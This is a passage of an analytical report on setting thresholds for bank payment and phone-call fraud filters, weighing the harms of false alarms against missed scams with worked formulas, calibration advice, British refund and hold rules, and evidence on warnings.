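*Using information and communication technology learnings to alleviate social isolation* describes a less encouraging trial, in which volunteers were meant to ring older people for 20 minutes a week over ten weeks. The calls slightly improved wellbeing but made no difference to loneliness. However, many volunteers dropped out and many people did not get regular calls. *Tackling social disconnection* (2024), a review of earlier reviews, reports an average short-term effect of 0.31 across 16 trials of one-to-one programmes of all kinds. Regular friendly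 calls therefore plausibly have an effect of about 0.1 to 0.5.

These trials added contact, whereas a filter removes it, so using them to estimate harm assumes that losing calls hurts about as much as gaining them helps. The Texas participants were offered 11 to 20 calls in four weeks, so a filter that stops one genuine call every five months is unlikely to make anyone measurably lonelier. But a filter's mistakes aren't random, and it may block the same caller every time. A grandmother whose old friend rings every Sunday from a withheld number would then lose about as many calls as the Spanish participants gained.

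One estimate of this contact's value is the cost of replacing it. Kahlon's 16 callers each received US$200, or about $27 (£20) for each person they were assigned. Paying the minimum wage for the Spanish students' calls and 25 hours of training would cost roughly £45 to £60 per person per month. Neither figure includes recruitment or supervision, and contact with an old friend is worth more than calls from a paid stranger, so £20 to £60 a month is a minimum.

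### Does loneliness raise the risk of being scammed?

A fraud filter might make people easier to deceive if losing calls makes them lonelier and loneliness makes them more likely to fall for a scam. The trials give some support for the first effect, but the evidence for the second is mostly correlational.

DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, surveyed 823 Americans aged 60 and over at addresses from which someone had sent money to mail scammers. Respondents answered three questions about how often they felt left out, felt isolated or lacked company. Those who scored one point higher on the resulting scale from 1 to 3 reported 46% more frauds in the past year, after adjusting for differences such as income and age.

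The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether loneliness or fraud came first. Being scammed can make people withdraw from others, and a third factor such as illness could cause both loneliness and fraud. Everyone surveyed lived at an address with a known victim, so the study also provides little evidence about why some people are never scammed.

DeLiema and colleagues found no clear relationship between fraud and how often people spoke to friends and family, or whether they lived alone. Feeling lonely seemed to matter more than the amount of contact. *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Age* (Han, 2024) similarly reports that, among 115 older adults, vulnerability to financial exploitation was related to the depth of their relationships but not their number. In a survey of 342 older Israelis, *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social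 Support* (Weissberger, 2024) found that the link between loneliness and vulnerability was weaker among people who felt well supported. If these patterns are causal, blocking one close friend may do more harm than blocking several acquaintances.

There is a little evidence on whether loneliness comes before or after financial vulnerability. In *Interpersonal Dysfunction Predicts Subsequent Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Adults*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2022) followed 26 people aged 50 or older for six months. When participants were lonelier or less satisfied with their relationships than usual, they tended to score higher on financial vulnerability two weeks later. Higher vulnerability did not clearly predict later loneliness, but a study of 26 people could easily miss such an effect. A bereavement or illness could also explain the pattern, by making someone lonely first and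 financially vulnerable soon afterwards.

Han and colleagues measured vulnerability to fraud, not actual fraud. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a similar questionnaire could predict fraud in a long-running American survey. Each extra point on a scale from 6 to 18 was associated with 62% higher odds of reporting fraud about four years later. But only 19 of the 304 people in the analysis reported fraud, and their average age was 62. The study did not test loneliness.

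These studies make the loop plausible but do not establish it. A rough calculation shows how large its effect could be. Kahlon's calls reduced loneliness by 1.1 points on a scale that adds up three answers. DeLiema's scale averages three similar answers, so the same change is about 0.37 points. If loneliness caused all of the difference that DeLiema found, a person whose loneliness rose by that much would suffer 1.46^0.37 = 1.15 times as many frauds. A filter that isolated her this much would have to prevent at least 13% of the frauds she would otherwise suffer to break even. A good phone filter might do that for someone who mainly gets scam calls, but it would be much harder for someone whose main risk is scam letters or websites, which the filter doesn't block.

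The 15% figure is close to a worst case because it is based on the assumptions that the whole correlation is causal and that the filter removes a great deal of valued contact. The evidence that answering unknown calls is dangerous is also weaker than it may appear. DeLiema and colleagues included answering unknown calls in a score for risky behaviour that was associated with more fraud. When they tested the habits separately, only entering prize draws and staying on the line with telemarketers showed a clear relationship with fraud.

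### The harm of a missed scam

The harm of a false alarm has to be weighed against the scams that a looser filter would let through. UK Finance's figures for 2025 imply an average loss of about £2,300 per authorised scam, but some losses are much larger. The refund rule covers up to £85,000 per claim. A refund moves the loss from the victim to the banks, so a calculation that covers everyone should still include it.

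Refunds do not remove the distress of being scammed. Frontier Economics analysed the PSR's January 2025 survey of scam victims and found that only 15% reported no long-term effect. Of those surveyed, 49% trusted other people less, 21% felt depressed or anxious and 18% felt less safe. Banks and consumer groups told Frontier that refunded victims still felt shame and doubted themselves, particularly after romance and investment scams. The survey relied on victims' own accounts and had no comparison group, but these effects are too common to dismiss.

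Claiming a refund can add to the harm. One person who supports victims told Frontier that a customer felt "the bank treated her worse than the criminal did". Most victims did not wait long for a decision, as firms in Frontier's data closed 78% of claims within five business days and 97% within the 35-day limit, but those with complicated or rejected claims could have a much worse time.

A missed scam may also be the first of several. The US postal inspectors who supplied DeLiema's addresses had 16,903 usable records of intercepted payments from the first 17 months. These came from only 2,857 addresses, or about six payments per address. Stopping the first payment could prevent several losses if it makes the victim realise they are being scammed.

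Filters also relieve worry. In the call-blocker trials, users became less worried about nuisance calls, and that benefit belongs in the calculation even if none of the blocked calls was a scam.

A few hours' delay to a single £25,000 payment is better than losing the money. But a bank may raise dozens of false alarms for each scam it catches, and their combined harm can exceed the loss it prevents. Supporters of strict filters often compare just one false alarm with one scam. The ombudsman in Miss R's case preferred a system that causes a little inconvenience to one that misses more fraud, and a Singaporean law professor told reporters that preventing a single scam would justify the 24-hour holds.

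### Ranges for a cost calculation

The table gives a range for each harm. Most of the payment figures come from complaints, and a bank should revise them once it has asked its own customers. Each estimate needs to be multiplied by how often the harm happens, since most false alarms will cause only the first one or two harms listed. Serious medical harm from a missed call has no defensible price here, so a phone company should try to prevent it by making sure calls from health services get through.

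| Harm | Range | Basis | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent getting a payment released | £5–£80 | Half an hour to six hours at £13 an hour | Fair; individual complaints |
| Worry over a payment released the same day | £0–£75 | No award to Miss R; £75 proposed in a minor case | Weak |
| Distress from a long or badly handled block | £75–£500 | Ombudsman cases | Fair for people who complain, unknown for others |
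| Loss of the only way to bank | £200–£1,200 | Payments to people who had other options | Weak; one reported example |
| Lost interest | 11p a day per £1,000 | 4% a year | Strong |
| Missed deadline, or relative left without money | £0 to the sum at stake | Reported claims and fears | Weak; frequency unknown |
| Missed medical call, if the hospital tries again | £0–£80 | Up to six hours spent rearranging | Assumption |
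| Loss of regular contact with a friend or relative | At least £20–£60 a month | Cost of replacing the calls | Indirect; trials of added calls |
| Higher fraud risk through isolation | 0–15% more frauds | Trial result combined with a correlation | Weak; cause not shown |
| Missed scam: money | About £2,300 on average | Reported British cases, 2025 | Strong for reported scams |
| Missed scam: lasting distress | £500–£5,000 | Halifax payment as a minimum; maximum is a judgement | Good that the harm exists, weak on its price |

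## Choosing the threshold

Once a bank has a rough price for each kind of mistake, it can work out how likely a scam has to be before interfering with a payment does more good than harm. The calculation uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the payment is a scam.
- L is the loss if a scam payment goes through.
- e is the chance that the bank's response, such as a hold, prevents that loss.
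- H is the harm that the response does if the payment is genuine.

### Deriving the rule

If the bank does nothing, the expected loss is p × L. If it acts, it may still fail to stop a scam, at an expected cost of p × (1 − e) × L, or it may hinder a genuine payment, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × H. Acting is better when:

p × L > p × (1 − e) × L + (1 − p) × H

Taking p × (1 − e) × L from both sides leaves p × e × L > (1 − p) × H. In words, the expected saving has to exceed the expected harm. Solving for p gives the threshold:

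p > H / (H + eL)

Suppose a hold on a £5,000 payment to a new recipient does £50 of harm on average to a genuine customer and stops half of scams, because some victims still insist on paying when the hold ends. The threshold for a hold is then 50 / (50 + 2,500), or about 2%. If blocking the whole account stops 90% of scams but does £1,000 of harm to a genuine customer, the threshold for a block is 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,500), or about 18%.

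Counting cases is one way to check the threshold. If the bank holds 100 payments of £5,000 that each have a 2% chance of being a scam, it hinders about 98 genuine customers, at a cost of £4,900. It also holds about two scams and stops one of them, which saves £5,000. The cost and the saving are nearly equal, as they should be at the threshold.

The 18% figure compares a block with doing nothing, but the bank could also hold the payment. If a payment has a 20% chance of being a scam, a hold has an expected net benefit of £460, compared with £100 for a block. The block does £950 more harm than the hold and stops another 40% of scams, so it is the better choice only above 950 / (950 + 2,000), or about 32%. This bank should therefore let payments through below 2%, hold them between 2% and 32%, and block the account above that.

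The thresholds also change with the size of the payment. The table uses the same assumptions about harm and effectiveness, and includes the £3,000 payment that the 78-year-old is sending to her grandson.

| Payment | Hold beats doing nothing above | Block beats doing nothing above | Block beats a hold above |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | 17% | 69% | 83% |
| £3,000 | 3.2% | 27% | 44% |
| £5,000 | 2.0% | 18% | 32% |
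| £25,000 | 0.4% | 4.3% | 8.7% |

The threshold in the last row is probably too low. Genuine payments of £25,000 are more likely than smaller ones to be for something like a house purchase, so delaying them is likely to do more harm. If the average harm of a hold were £500, the threshold would be 3.8%.

The first row fits what one firm told Frontier Economics, that prevention of scams involving small, one-off payments was "almost non-existent" because so many alerts could overwhelm its staff or burden genuine customers. But criminals can exploit high thresholds for small payments. Some firms said that after they tightened controls on large payments, fraudsters told victims to send several smaller ones. L should therefore be the total the scam would go on to take. If a £500 payment is likely to be the first of several worth £5,000 in total, and stopping it would end the scam, the right threshold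 is 2%.

Phone companies can use the same formula, but the average scam call does far less than £5,000 of harm because most people who answer one lose nothing. Suppose that one answered scam call in 1,000 leads to a loss of £2,300, that each also causes 50p of annoyance, and that missing a genuine call from an unfamiliar number costs £5 on average. A block that works 90% of the time is then worthwhile only if the probability that the call is a scam is above about 66%. For someone who would lose money on one scam call in 50, the threshold falls to about 11%, which is another reason to fit strict call blockers in the homes most at risk rather than everywhere.

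### When the harm is uncertain

The £50 harm of a hold is a guess, and the threshold is sensitive to it. For the £5,000 payment, an average harm of £10 gives a threshold of 0.4%, and £150 gives 5.7%. The hold's effectiveness matters as much. If it stopped only a quarter of scams, a £50 harm would give a threshold of 3.8%.

Rare losses, such as a forfeited deposit, also make the average hard to estimate. Suppose nine holds in ten cost the customer £10 and the tenth costs £410, for an average of £50. A bank that asked only a few customers might hear only about the £10 cases, set its threshold at 0.4%, and hold many payments it should have let through.

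Knowing which kind of payment it is handling would help the bank more than a better average. If staff ask how much a delay would cost, they can apply a threshold of 0.4% to customers who can wait and 14% to those who would lose £410. But criminals can coach victims to claim a deadline, so urgency may also mean that a scam is more likely. The bank could use recordings of its own calls to learn how often genuine and deceived customers say the money is urgent, and then decide whether urgency should make it more or less willing to hold a payment.

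### Calibrating the scores

The formula requires a probability, and many risk scores are not probabilities. A score that runs from 0 to 999 may rank payments well without showing how likely any of them is to be a scam. A calibrated score matches the real frequency, so about two in every 100 payments scored at 2% turn out to be scams.

A fraud score expressed as a percentage can greatly overstate the chance that a payment is a scam. Scams are so rare that engineers often train a model on a sample in which half of the payments are scams. In that sample, a score of 90% means there are nine scams for every genuine payment. In actual use, only about 88 payments in a million are scams, so payments with the same score would include about 792 (9 × 88) scams for every million genuine payments, or about 0.08%. A bank that treated the score as a 90% chance of a scam would block accounts over payments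 that did not justify even a hold.

To check calibration, a bank can group past payments by score and count the scams in each group. Each group needs many payments, because even if the bank found 20 scams among 1,000 payments that scored 2%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%.

Scam counts are also too low because some victims report late or never. In Frontier Economics' data on reported scam payments made between April and December 2023, 84% came to light within three months. Investment scams can take 18 months or longer to surface. In the Payment Systems Regulator's January 2025 survey, only 51% of victims had tried to get their money back. If the observed scam rate is 1%, the true rate could therefore be 2% or more, which is enough to change the decision on a £5,000 payment.

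A score can also lose its calibration as the amount of fraud changes. According to Frontier Economics, scams fell from 122 to 90 per million Faster Payments between 2023 and the year to September 2025. If they had fallen evenly across all kinds of payment, a payment scored at 2% by a model calibrated in 2023 would have had about a 1.5% chance of being a scam two years later. But payments in advance-fee scams, where the victim pays a fee to release a larger sum, rose to about 2.5 times their earlier number, so a bank should check its scores separately for each type of scam.

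Stopped payments are the hardest to check because the bank doesn't see what would have happened if they had gone through. The bank could release a small random sample of payments that score close to the threshold, with a warning to the customer, and count how many customers report a scam. Stopping and releasing a payment near the threshold have almost the same expected cost, so this experiment would cost little on average. A few scams would still get through, and the bank should promise to refund those customers in full.

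British refund rules add another reason to calibrate. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), a bank can refuse to refund a customer who recklessly ignored its warning only if the warning gave a "clear assessment of the probability" that the payment was a scam. At a 2% threshold, an honest bank would tell the grandmother that 49 in 50 payments like hers are genuine. Many customers would reasonably go ahead after reading that.

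### Why a bank's own threshold is lower

So far, H and L have included harm to everyone. A bank deciding on commercial grounds would count only its own losses. Suppose it refunds a scam victim the full £5,000, recovers half from the bank that received the money, and loses only £5, through complaints and lost business, when a hold does £50 of harm to a genuine customer. Its threshold for a hold would then be 5 / (5 + 0.5 × 2,500), or about 0.4%.

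The bank would then hold payments at one-fifth of the scam probability that would justify a hold if everyone's costs were counted. For example, holding a £5,000 payment with a 1% chance of being a scam saves the bank about £12.50 in expected refunds and costs it about £5. Across everyone affected, the hold saves £25 but does £49.50 of harm. Customers bear most of that harm, usually without knowing why the bank held their payment.

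The £5 is an assumption, and other costs can push the bank's threshold up or down. If each held payment takes £10 of staff time, the bank's threshold rises to 1.2%, while the threshold that counts everyone's costs rises only to 2.4%. Scam claims are also expensive to handle, which lowers the bank's threshold. A bank that refunds less has a higher threshold and will hold fewer payments. Banks that had not signed an earlier voluntary refund code refunded only 35% of their customers' scam losses in 2025, a share that includes some scams outside the current rule. At that rate, and without staff costs, the bank's threshold would be about 1.1%.

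A bank that never refunded victims and worried only about its reputation might let through payments that were probably scams. Banks therefore need some incentive to stop scams, but a refund rule gives them no comparable incentive to avoid false alarms. Charging banks for each genuine payment they hold too long, or publishing figures on false alarms, could give them one.

### The British refund rule

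Britain's rule took effect on 7 October 2024. It covers payments by individuals, very small businesses and charities over Faster Payments and CHAPS, the system for large same-day transfers. The victim's bank normally has to refund the money within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, but can deduct up to £100 from each claim. It can then recover half from the receiving bank. The rule excludes international payments, disputes with genuine traders, and most payments that customers make to accounts they control.

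A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. Gross negligence means a "significant degree of carelessness", such as ignoring a specific warning or delaying a report, and the bank has to prove it. According to the PSR, banks across the market rejected 3% of claims on this ground in the first 18 months. But Frontier Economics found that one firm rejected 28% of claims by value on this ground in the first year.

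If a customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves from the scam, the bank cannot deduct the £100 or refuse the claim for carelessness. The Payment Systems Regulator says that a sign of vulnerability does not automatically exempt a customer, and that banks have to consider each case.

This protection gives a bank more reason to stop a vulnerable customer's payment, though the difference is often small. On a £5,000 scam, a bank that deducts £100 and rejects 3% of claims for carelessness would expect to refund about £4,750 to an ordinary customer and £5,000 to a vulnerable one. That 5% increase in the expected refund barely changes the bank's threshold. At the firm that rejected 28% of claims by value, the increase would be about 40%. The effect is largest for small payments. On a £150 scam, a bank that deducts £100 would refund £50 to an ordinary customer and the full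 £150 to a vulnerable one.

A bank can act on this incentive only if it knows who is vulnerable before the payment. Even after a scam, banks seem to disagree about who is vulnerable. Frontier Economics found that vulnerable customers made 17% of claims overall, but the share reported by individual firms ranged from 2% to 38%. Customers differ between banks, but probably not enough to explain a 19-fold gap. A bank that rarely recognises vulnerability has little reason under the refund rule to treat vulnerable customers' payments differently, and it may also wrongly reject their claims.

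### Losses after the rule began

To measure the rule's effect, Frontier Economics compared monthly scam losses over Faster Payments from April to December 2023 with those from October 2024 to September 2025. It left out the months between, when many banks were preparing for the rule, and adjusted for a rise in scams each summer. It assigned each scam to the month of the payment and counted only those reported within six months, so that recent months did not look better because victims had not yet come forward.

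Losses fell by an average of £6.1 million a month (21%), or £73 million a year. Other reasonable choices of preparation period and seasonal adjustment gave falls of £5.5 million to about £7.7 million a month. Use of Faster Payments grew over the same period, so losses fell more steeply as a share of the money sent, from £181 to £116 per £1 million.

The Payment Systems Regulator attributes the fall to the policy. Comparing losses before and after cannot establish that, because the rule applied to nearly every bank at once and left no comparison group. Differences between banks are better evidence. The five banks whose customers sent the largest share of their payments, by value, to scammers reduced that share by 43% to 88%, while changes at the five with the lowest shares ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. Some of this would have happened anyway, since an unusually bad period is usually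 followed by a more ordinary one.

Banks' own accounts suggest that the effect is real. One bank that had not signed the voluntary code feared that its losses could reach £15 million to £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a project that introduced a system for holding suspicious payments, and the bank told Frontier Economics that the financial risk was the main reason for the investment. Of the 12 firms outside the code that described their actions, six had introduced or changed payment delays, compared with two of 11 firms inside it. The formula predicts this difference, because the stake of a bank that had refunded nobody would rise sharply, while the stake of a bank that already refunded its customers in full would halve, since it could now recover half from the receiving bank.

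Another firm outside the code reported that a 207% rise in its weekly alerts in 2025 contributed to a 193% rise in the value of fraud it prevented. If both figures are right, the additional alerts prevented almost as much fraud each as the original ones, so the old threshold was probably too high. But if the firm counts every cancelled payment as prevented fraud, the second figure means little. The test for lowering a threshold is what share of the additional alerts are scams, because the precision of all alerts together can look acceptable even when few of the additional ones are.

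Losses may since have risen again. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance figures showing authorised scam losses of £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. These figures count cases by the date the bank closed them and include international payments, so they are not directly comparable with the 21% fall. Late reports of old scams can explain part of the rise, but less of it the longer the rule has been in force. The 21% fall is best treated as a first-year result. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult on changes to the rule in December 2026 and publish its decision in May 2027, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

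### Age and vulnerability as inputs

One firm told Frontier Economics that it focuses on people likely to be scammed, including "the elderly with a lot of balance", to avoid unnecessary friction for other customers. A bank can do this in two ways, with different effects. It can use age to estimate p, the chance that a payment is a scam. Or it can set a lower threshold for older customers and stop their payments at a probability it would accept for anyone else.

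Using age to estimate p can reduce false alarms for older people. Long pauses while entering account details may suggest that a 30-year-old is taking instructions from a criminal over the phone, but they may be normal for an 80-year-old, and a model that ignores age could mistake them for signs of a scam. Because older Americans are less likely than younger adults to report losing money to fraud, a well-calibrated model might give some of their payments lower scores. A bank can train the model with and without age and check which version is better calibrated for customers over 75.

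The argument for a lower threshold is that L can be larger for older and vulnerable users. Older victims often lose more money, and a 78-year-old has less time to earn it back than a 35-year-old. British refunds weaken this argument, but they do not cover most international payments or losses above £85,000. A bank may also reasonably expect a victim with dementia to keep paying until somebody intervenes.

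But H, the harm of a hold, may be higher too, as it is for someone who is housebound. If the loss and the harm both double, the threshold stays the same, because it depends only on their ratio. If a customer's loss counts for one and a half times as much and the harm of a hold for three times as much, the threshold for a £5,000 payment rises from 2% to 3.8%. So vulnerability is as much a reason for gentler and faster help as for more frequent holds.

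A lower threshold also affects many people who have done nothing unusual for their age. Suppose older customers make 3,000 genuine payments and 46 scam payments of £5,000 each, all with scores between 1% and 2%. Lowering their threshold from 2% to 1% would stop 23 of the scams, saving £115,000, but would do £150,000 of harm to the genuine customers. To justify the change, a loss to an older customer would have to count for at least 1.3 times as much as the same loss to a younger one, while the harm of a hold counted the same for both. Some people would accept that, but the 3,000 customers might not, particularly if they learned that a 45-year-old could have made the same payment without a hold.

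A system that treats customers as easily fooled because of their age also stereotypes them, and a retired accountant who checks her balance every morning has good reason to resent that. The bank would usually do better to consider her own circumstances, such as a recent bereavement she has told it about, an earlier scam, or a payment unlike any she has made before. Removing age from the model does not guarantee equal treatment, since a landline number, pension income and a decades-old account can all indicate a customer's age.

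British law gives banks considerable freedom to consider age when setting a threshold. The Equality Act 2010 bans age discrimination in services but exempts financial services, including payments. A bank that considers age when assessing risk must use relevant information from a source on which it is reasonable to rely. The bank's own calibrated fraud data might meet that test, but a general belief that old people are gullible would not. The Act has no equivalent exception for disability in payments, so a bank that held a customer's payments simply because she had a dementia diagnosis could be discriminating unlawfully. Banks must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers.

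In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts lenders' use of age, but it does not cover transfers from a customer's own account. No federal law generally bars a bank from considering age when it monitors transfers, though state laws vary. Some rules that allow firms to delay suspicious transactions apply specifically to people aged 65 and over. The Americans with Disabilities Act does cover banks, so a blanket restriction on customers with a particular disability carries more legal risk than one based on age.

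### False-alarm ceilings, staff capacity and customers' own settings

A bank that does not trust its estimates of harm could instead cap false positives at, for example, one in 1,000 genuine payments. Managers can explain a cap easily and can largely check it even when some outcomes are missing. Almost all payments are genuine, so the share of all payments flagged is close to the false-positive rate. But a cap treats a delayed £20 payment the same as a delayed house deposit. Across Faster Payments, a cap of one in 1,000 would also allow about 5.5 million false alarms a year.

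Ratios such as Pay.UK's five false alarms for each scam have a similar weakness, because the acceptable ratio depends on the size of the payment. For a hold that costs £50 and stops half of scams, the formula allows up to 50 false alarms per scam when the payment is £5,000, but only about seven when it is £750, which is close to the average scam payment in Frontier Economics' data. Five to one is a sensible limit for typical scam payments but far too strict for large ones. A ceiling on the ratio works better alongside the formula, as protection against errors in the scores. The bank could also limit how often it holds any one customer's payments in a year, so that repeated mistakes do not fall on the same person.

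The number of staff who can talk to customers limits how many payments many banks can stop. A fraud technology company told Frontier Economics that "there are only so many payments you can stop". Persuading a romance-scam victim can take several calls, some lasting hours. One large bank spent £3.6 million on additional fraud staff and higher grades for existing ones. It says this and new technology helped raise the share of scam money it detects from about 37% in 2021 to 53% in 2025, but it did not say how many genuine customers its larger team had called.

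If staff can handle only 300 alerts a day, choosing the 300 payments with the highest scores can be a mistake. Holding a £200 payment with a 20% chance of being a scam has an expected benefit of £20 and an expected harm of £40. Holding a £10,000 payment with a 3% chance has an expected benefit of £150 and an expected harm of £48.50. Staff should review the second payment and let the first go through, although the first has a score nearly seven times as high.

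If a bank sets its threshold to suit its review queue, the same payment may also go through on a quiet day but not on a busy one, or the reverse. If staff cannot reach the held payments in time, as happened at one Australian bank, the holds harm genuine customers just as much but stop hardly any scams. A bank in this position should raise its threshold until the queue is short enough for staff to clear.

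Customers could also set their own threshold. They know things that the bank does not, such as whether they are about to buy a house or how much a missed scam would distress them. A retired accountant could keep the standard setting, while a recently widowed man who distrusts his own judgement could ask for a hold on every first payment to a new recipient. Protection could then vary between customers without the bank using their age. Many banking apps already offer a simple version by letting customers lower their daily transfer limit.

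Customers can't tell from the label "high protection" how often a setting will hold their genuine payments. The bank could describe each setting by that rate. A customer who pays 20 new recipients a year should expect about one false alarm every five years if the setting holds one genuine payment in 100, and two a year if it holds one in ten. People can weigh those numbers against a possible scam much more easily than they can weigh a threshold of 2%.

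Criminals would try to talk victims into choosing the weakest setting. To make that harder, a bank can apply stricter settings immediately and delay weaker ones by a few days. Customers with a genuine reason to act quickly would then have to plan ahead or use another route. Relatives should not be able to change the setting without the customer's agreement or legal authority, because some older customers have money stolen by their own family.

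Most people will probably never open the settings page, and those who most need protection may be the least likely to. The bank still has to choose a default for them, and a sensible one is the threshold it arrives at when it counts the customer's inconvenience in full.

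## Choosing what happens after an alert: warning, delay or block

When a payment's score passes the threshold, a bank can do anything from showing a message to freezing all the customer's accounts. Stronger responses tend to stop more scams but do more harm to genuine customers, so each response needs its own threshold. The evidence is best for the mildest responses, because researchers can show warnings to people at random but can hardly freeze accounts at random.

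### Warnings and buttons

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested how warnings affect genuine payments as well as scams. About 9,000 British adults used an imitation banking app to make or cancel three payments: a bill for a new kitchen, a laptop from Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One was a scam with tell-tale signs, and the other two were genuine. Participants earned money for making genuine payments and lost money if they cancelled a genuine payment or paid the scammer.

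The researchers randomly assigned people to eight versions of the app. The standard version copied a real British bank's app, including its warnings. Others showed warnings mainly on payments the app flagged as risky, added messages about how much the customer could lose, or added prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank. The table uses preliminary results for 8,606 participants from Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021). Open Banking, which sets Britain's technical standards for payments started through other firms, commissioned the experiment.

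| Version of the app | Participants who paid the scammer | Genuine payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Standard warnings, loss messages | 18% | 51% |
| Standard warnings, buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Standard warnings, loss messages, buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Warnings on risky payments | 23% | 65% |
| Warnings on risky payments, loss messages | 23% | 67% |
| Warnings on risky payments, buttons | 4% | 50% |
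| Warnings on risky payments, loss messages, buttons | 6% | 49% |

The buttons made far more difference than the wording. Every version that clearly reduced scams also reduced genuine payments, but the drop in genuine payments was smaller when warnings appeared only for risky payments. Without buttons, limiting warnings to risky payments let more genuine payments through and had no clear effect on scams.

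A third of the payments in the experiment were scams, far more than a bank would find among its alerts. Suppose a bank flags 1,000 payments of £3,000, of which 20 are scams, and adding the buttons has the same effect as in the versions that warned only about risky payments. The buttons would stop about four scams, saving £11,400, but about 147 genuine customers would not pay. Losses of about £78 for each of those customers, or six hours of their time at £13 an hour, would cancel out the saving. The 78-year-old would lose much less than that if she saved her payment, rang her grandson and paid that evening, but the loss would be much greater if she gave up and he lost the flat.

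The effects would probably be smaller in real life. The instructions warned participants that some payments might not be legitimate, and even with the standard app they failed to make 43% of the genuine ones. National Australia Bank's real customers abandoned only 12% of payments after a prompt. Open Banking acknowledges that some of the genuine payments may have looked suspicious. Participants also had only pennies at stake, and no criminal was on the phone telling them to ignore the warning. A question that stops the payment can be much harsher than a warning. Santander's marketplace question initially stopped about one genuine purchase in five.

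The experiment also measured the effect of false alarms by having some participants use a version of the risk-based app that wrongly classed some genuine payments as risky. Their rate of making genuine payments was about three percentage points lower than that of people whose app made no such mistakes. Each false warning presumably had a larger effect, since the three-point difference is an average that includes genuine payments the app classed correctly.

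Warnings may work differently on phone calls. Sharevski and colleagues followed their mock scam call only as far as the "press one" prompt, so their results don't show whether a spoken warning would stop someone from giving out bank details later in the call.

Some people now let AI agents shop for them, and a warning can go to the agent instead. *ScamWorld* (2026) added one line to the user's request, telling the agent that some websites might be scams and to check before paying. Across three models, the share of runs in which a scam website deceived the agent fell by 24 percentage points, while task completion on legitimate sites fell by only three. That is a better trade-off than the human participants made, perhaps because software reads every warning. But the test involved websites, and an urgent request from a relative may be harder for an agent to judge.

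### Do people stop listening?

Because most alerts are false, a customer may see dozens of mistaken warnings before a correct one. If she learns to ignore them, each false alarm makes the next real scam more likely to succeed.

Akesson and colleagues found some sign of fatigue. Loss messages reduced the share of people who paid the scammer by 18% overall, but had no statistically significant effect when the scam was the third payment. The buttons still worked then, and the best version with buttons reduced fraud by 94%. People whose app had raised false alarms were not significantly more likely to pay the scammer, so the fatigue may have come from seeing similar messages repeatedly, whether or not they were right. Participants also made only three payments in one sitting, which can't reproduce the effect of years of warnings.

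Longer studies mostly measure how quickly people forget. The review *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes one message that seemed to lose its effect over time. It also covers an experiment in which 2,600 Americans saw a short video or text about investment fraud, or nothing. The video or text made people less interested in fraudulent investments. The effect faded but lasted at least six months.

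Many customers may not read warnings. Finextra's *Banks' scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks* reports a survey in which only 33% of British adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. The survey was done for a company that sells fraud prevention and so has an interest in showing that banks' present warnings fail, but the figure is plausible.

A bank could check its own records to see whether customers abandon payments less often at their tenth warning than at their first, and whether those who have seen many false warnings later report more scams. Customers who get many warnings differ from those who get few, so the fairest test would be to stop showing the least useful warnings to a random group of customers for a year.

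### Holding a payment in Britain

A hold gives customers time to think or speak to someone, which they may not do if they can dismiss a warning in two seconds. British banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have had until the end of the fourth if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has defrauded the customer. A bank could therefore hold a payment ordered on the Thursday before Easter until the Friday of the following week.

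The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, explains how banks should use the power to delay payments in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). Reasonable grounds must have an objective factual basis and be more than speculation, but the bank need not be certain. An unusual payment is only a reason to ask questions, because even people with regular habits sometimes make one. The bank must establish its grounds and tell the customer about the delay by the end of the next business day, normally with the reason.

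The bank can use the extra days only to contact the customer or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank. It has to send the money as soon as it decides the payment should go ahead, so it cannot make every customer wait four days.

The FCA sets no minimum probability for suspicion. A 2% chance of fraud may justify holding a £5,000 payment on cost grounds, but it seems a weak basis for suspicion on its own. A bank can first pause a payment for a few hours, within the ordinary deadline, while staff ring the customer, and use the longer hold only if they find something specific, such as a fraud report about the receiving account.

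The bank has to pay any interest or charges its customer directly incurs because of the extended hold, including another company's late-payment fee. It does not have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment. The FCA clarified this limit after the industry complained that its draft did not show how narrow the liability was. If the grandmother's grandson loses the flat, the bank owes him nothing under this rule, because he is not its customer.

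Some banks worried that if they refused a payment, a customer who trusted the criminal would pay from another bank. The FCA confirmed that staff can also try to dissuade the customer from paying another way. During the hold, the money stays in the customer's account but can't be spent.

Nobody has published a count of how many extended holds were unnecessary. The FCA expects banks to record why they held each payment, for how long, whether it went through and whether the customer was vulnerable. During the consultation, a few respondents asked the FCA to collect figures on correct and mistaken holds as well. The FCA chose to start with its normal supervision and consult on permanent reporting later.

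### Singapore's 24-hour rule

Singapore's seven main retail banks can delay or block a payment without judging the customer or the recipient. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), the rule covers current and savings accounts holding at least S$50,000. It applies when a digital payment would bring total withdrawals over 24 hours to more than half of the balance. The bank then holds that payment for 24 hours or rejects it, and does the same with later digital payments from the account. Regular payments and some bills are exempt.

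The 24-hour hold is meant to give victims a "cognitive break". If the customer does nothing, the bank sends the money when the hold ends. If the bank rejects the payment instead, the customer has to verify it and start again, which is harder for someone who struggles with the app.

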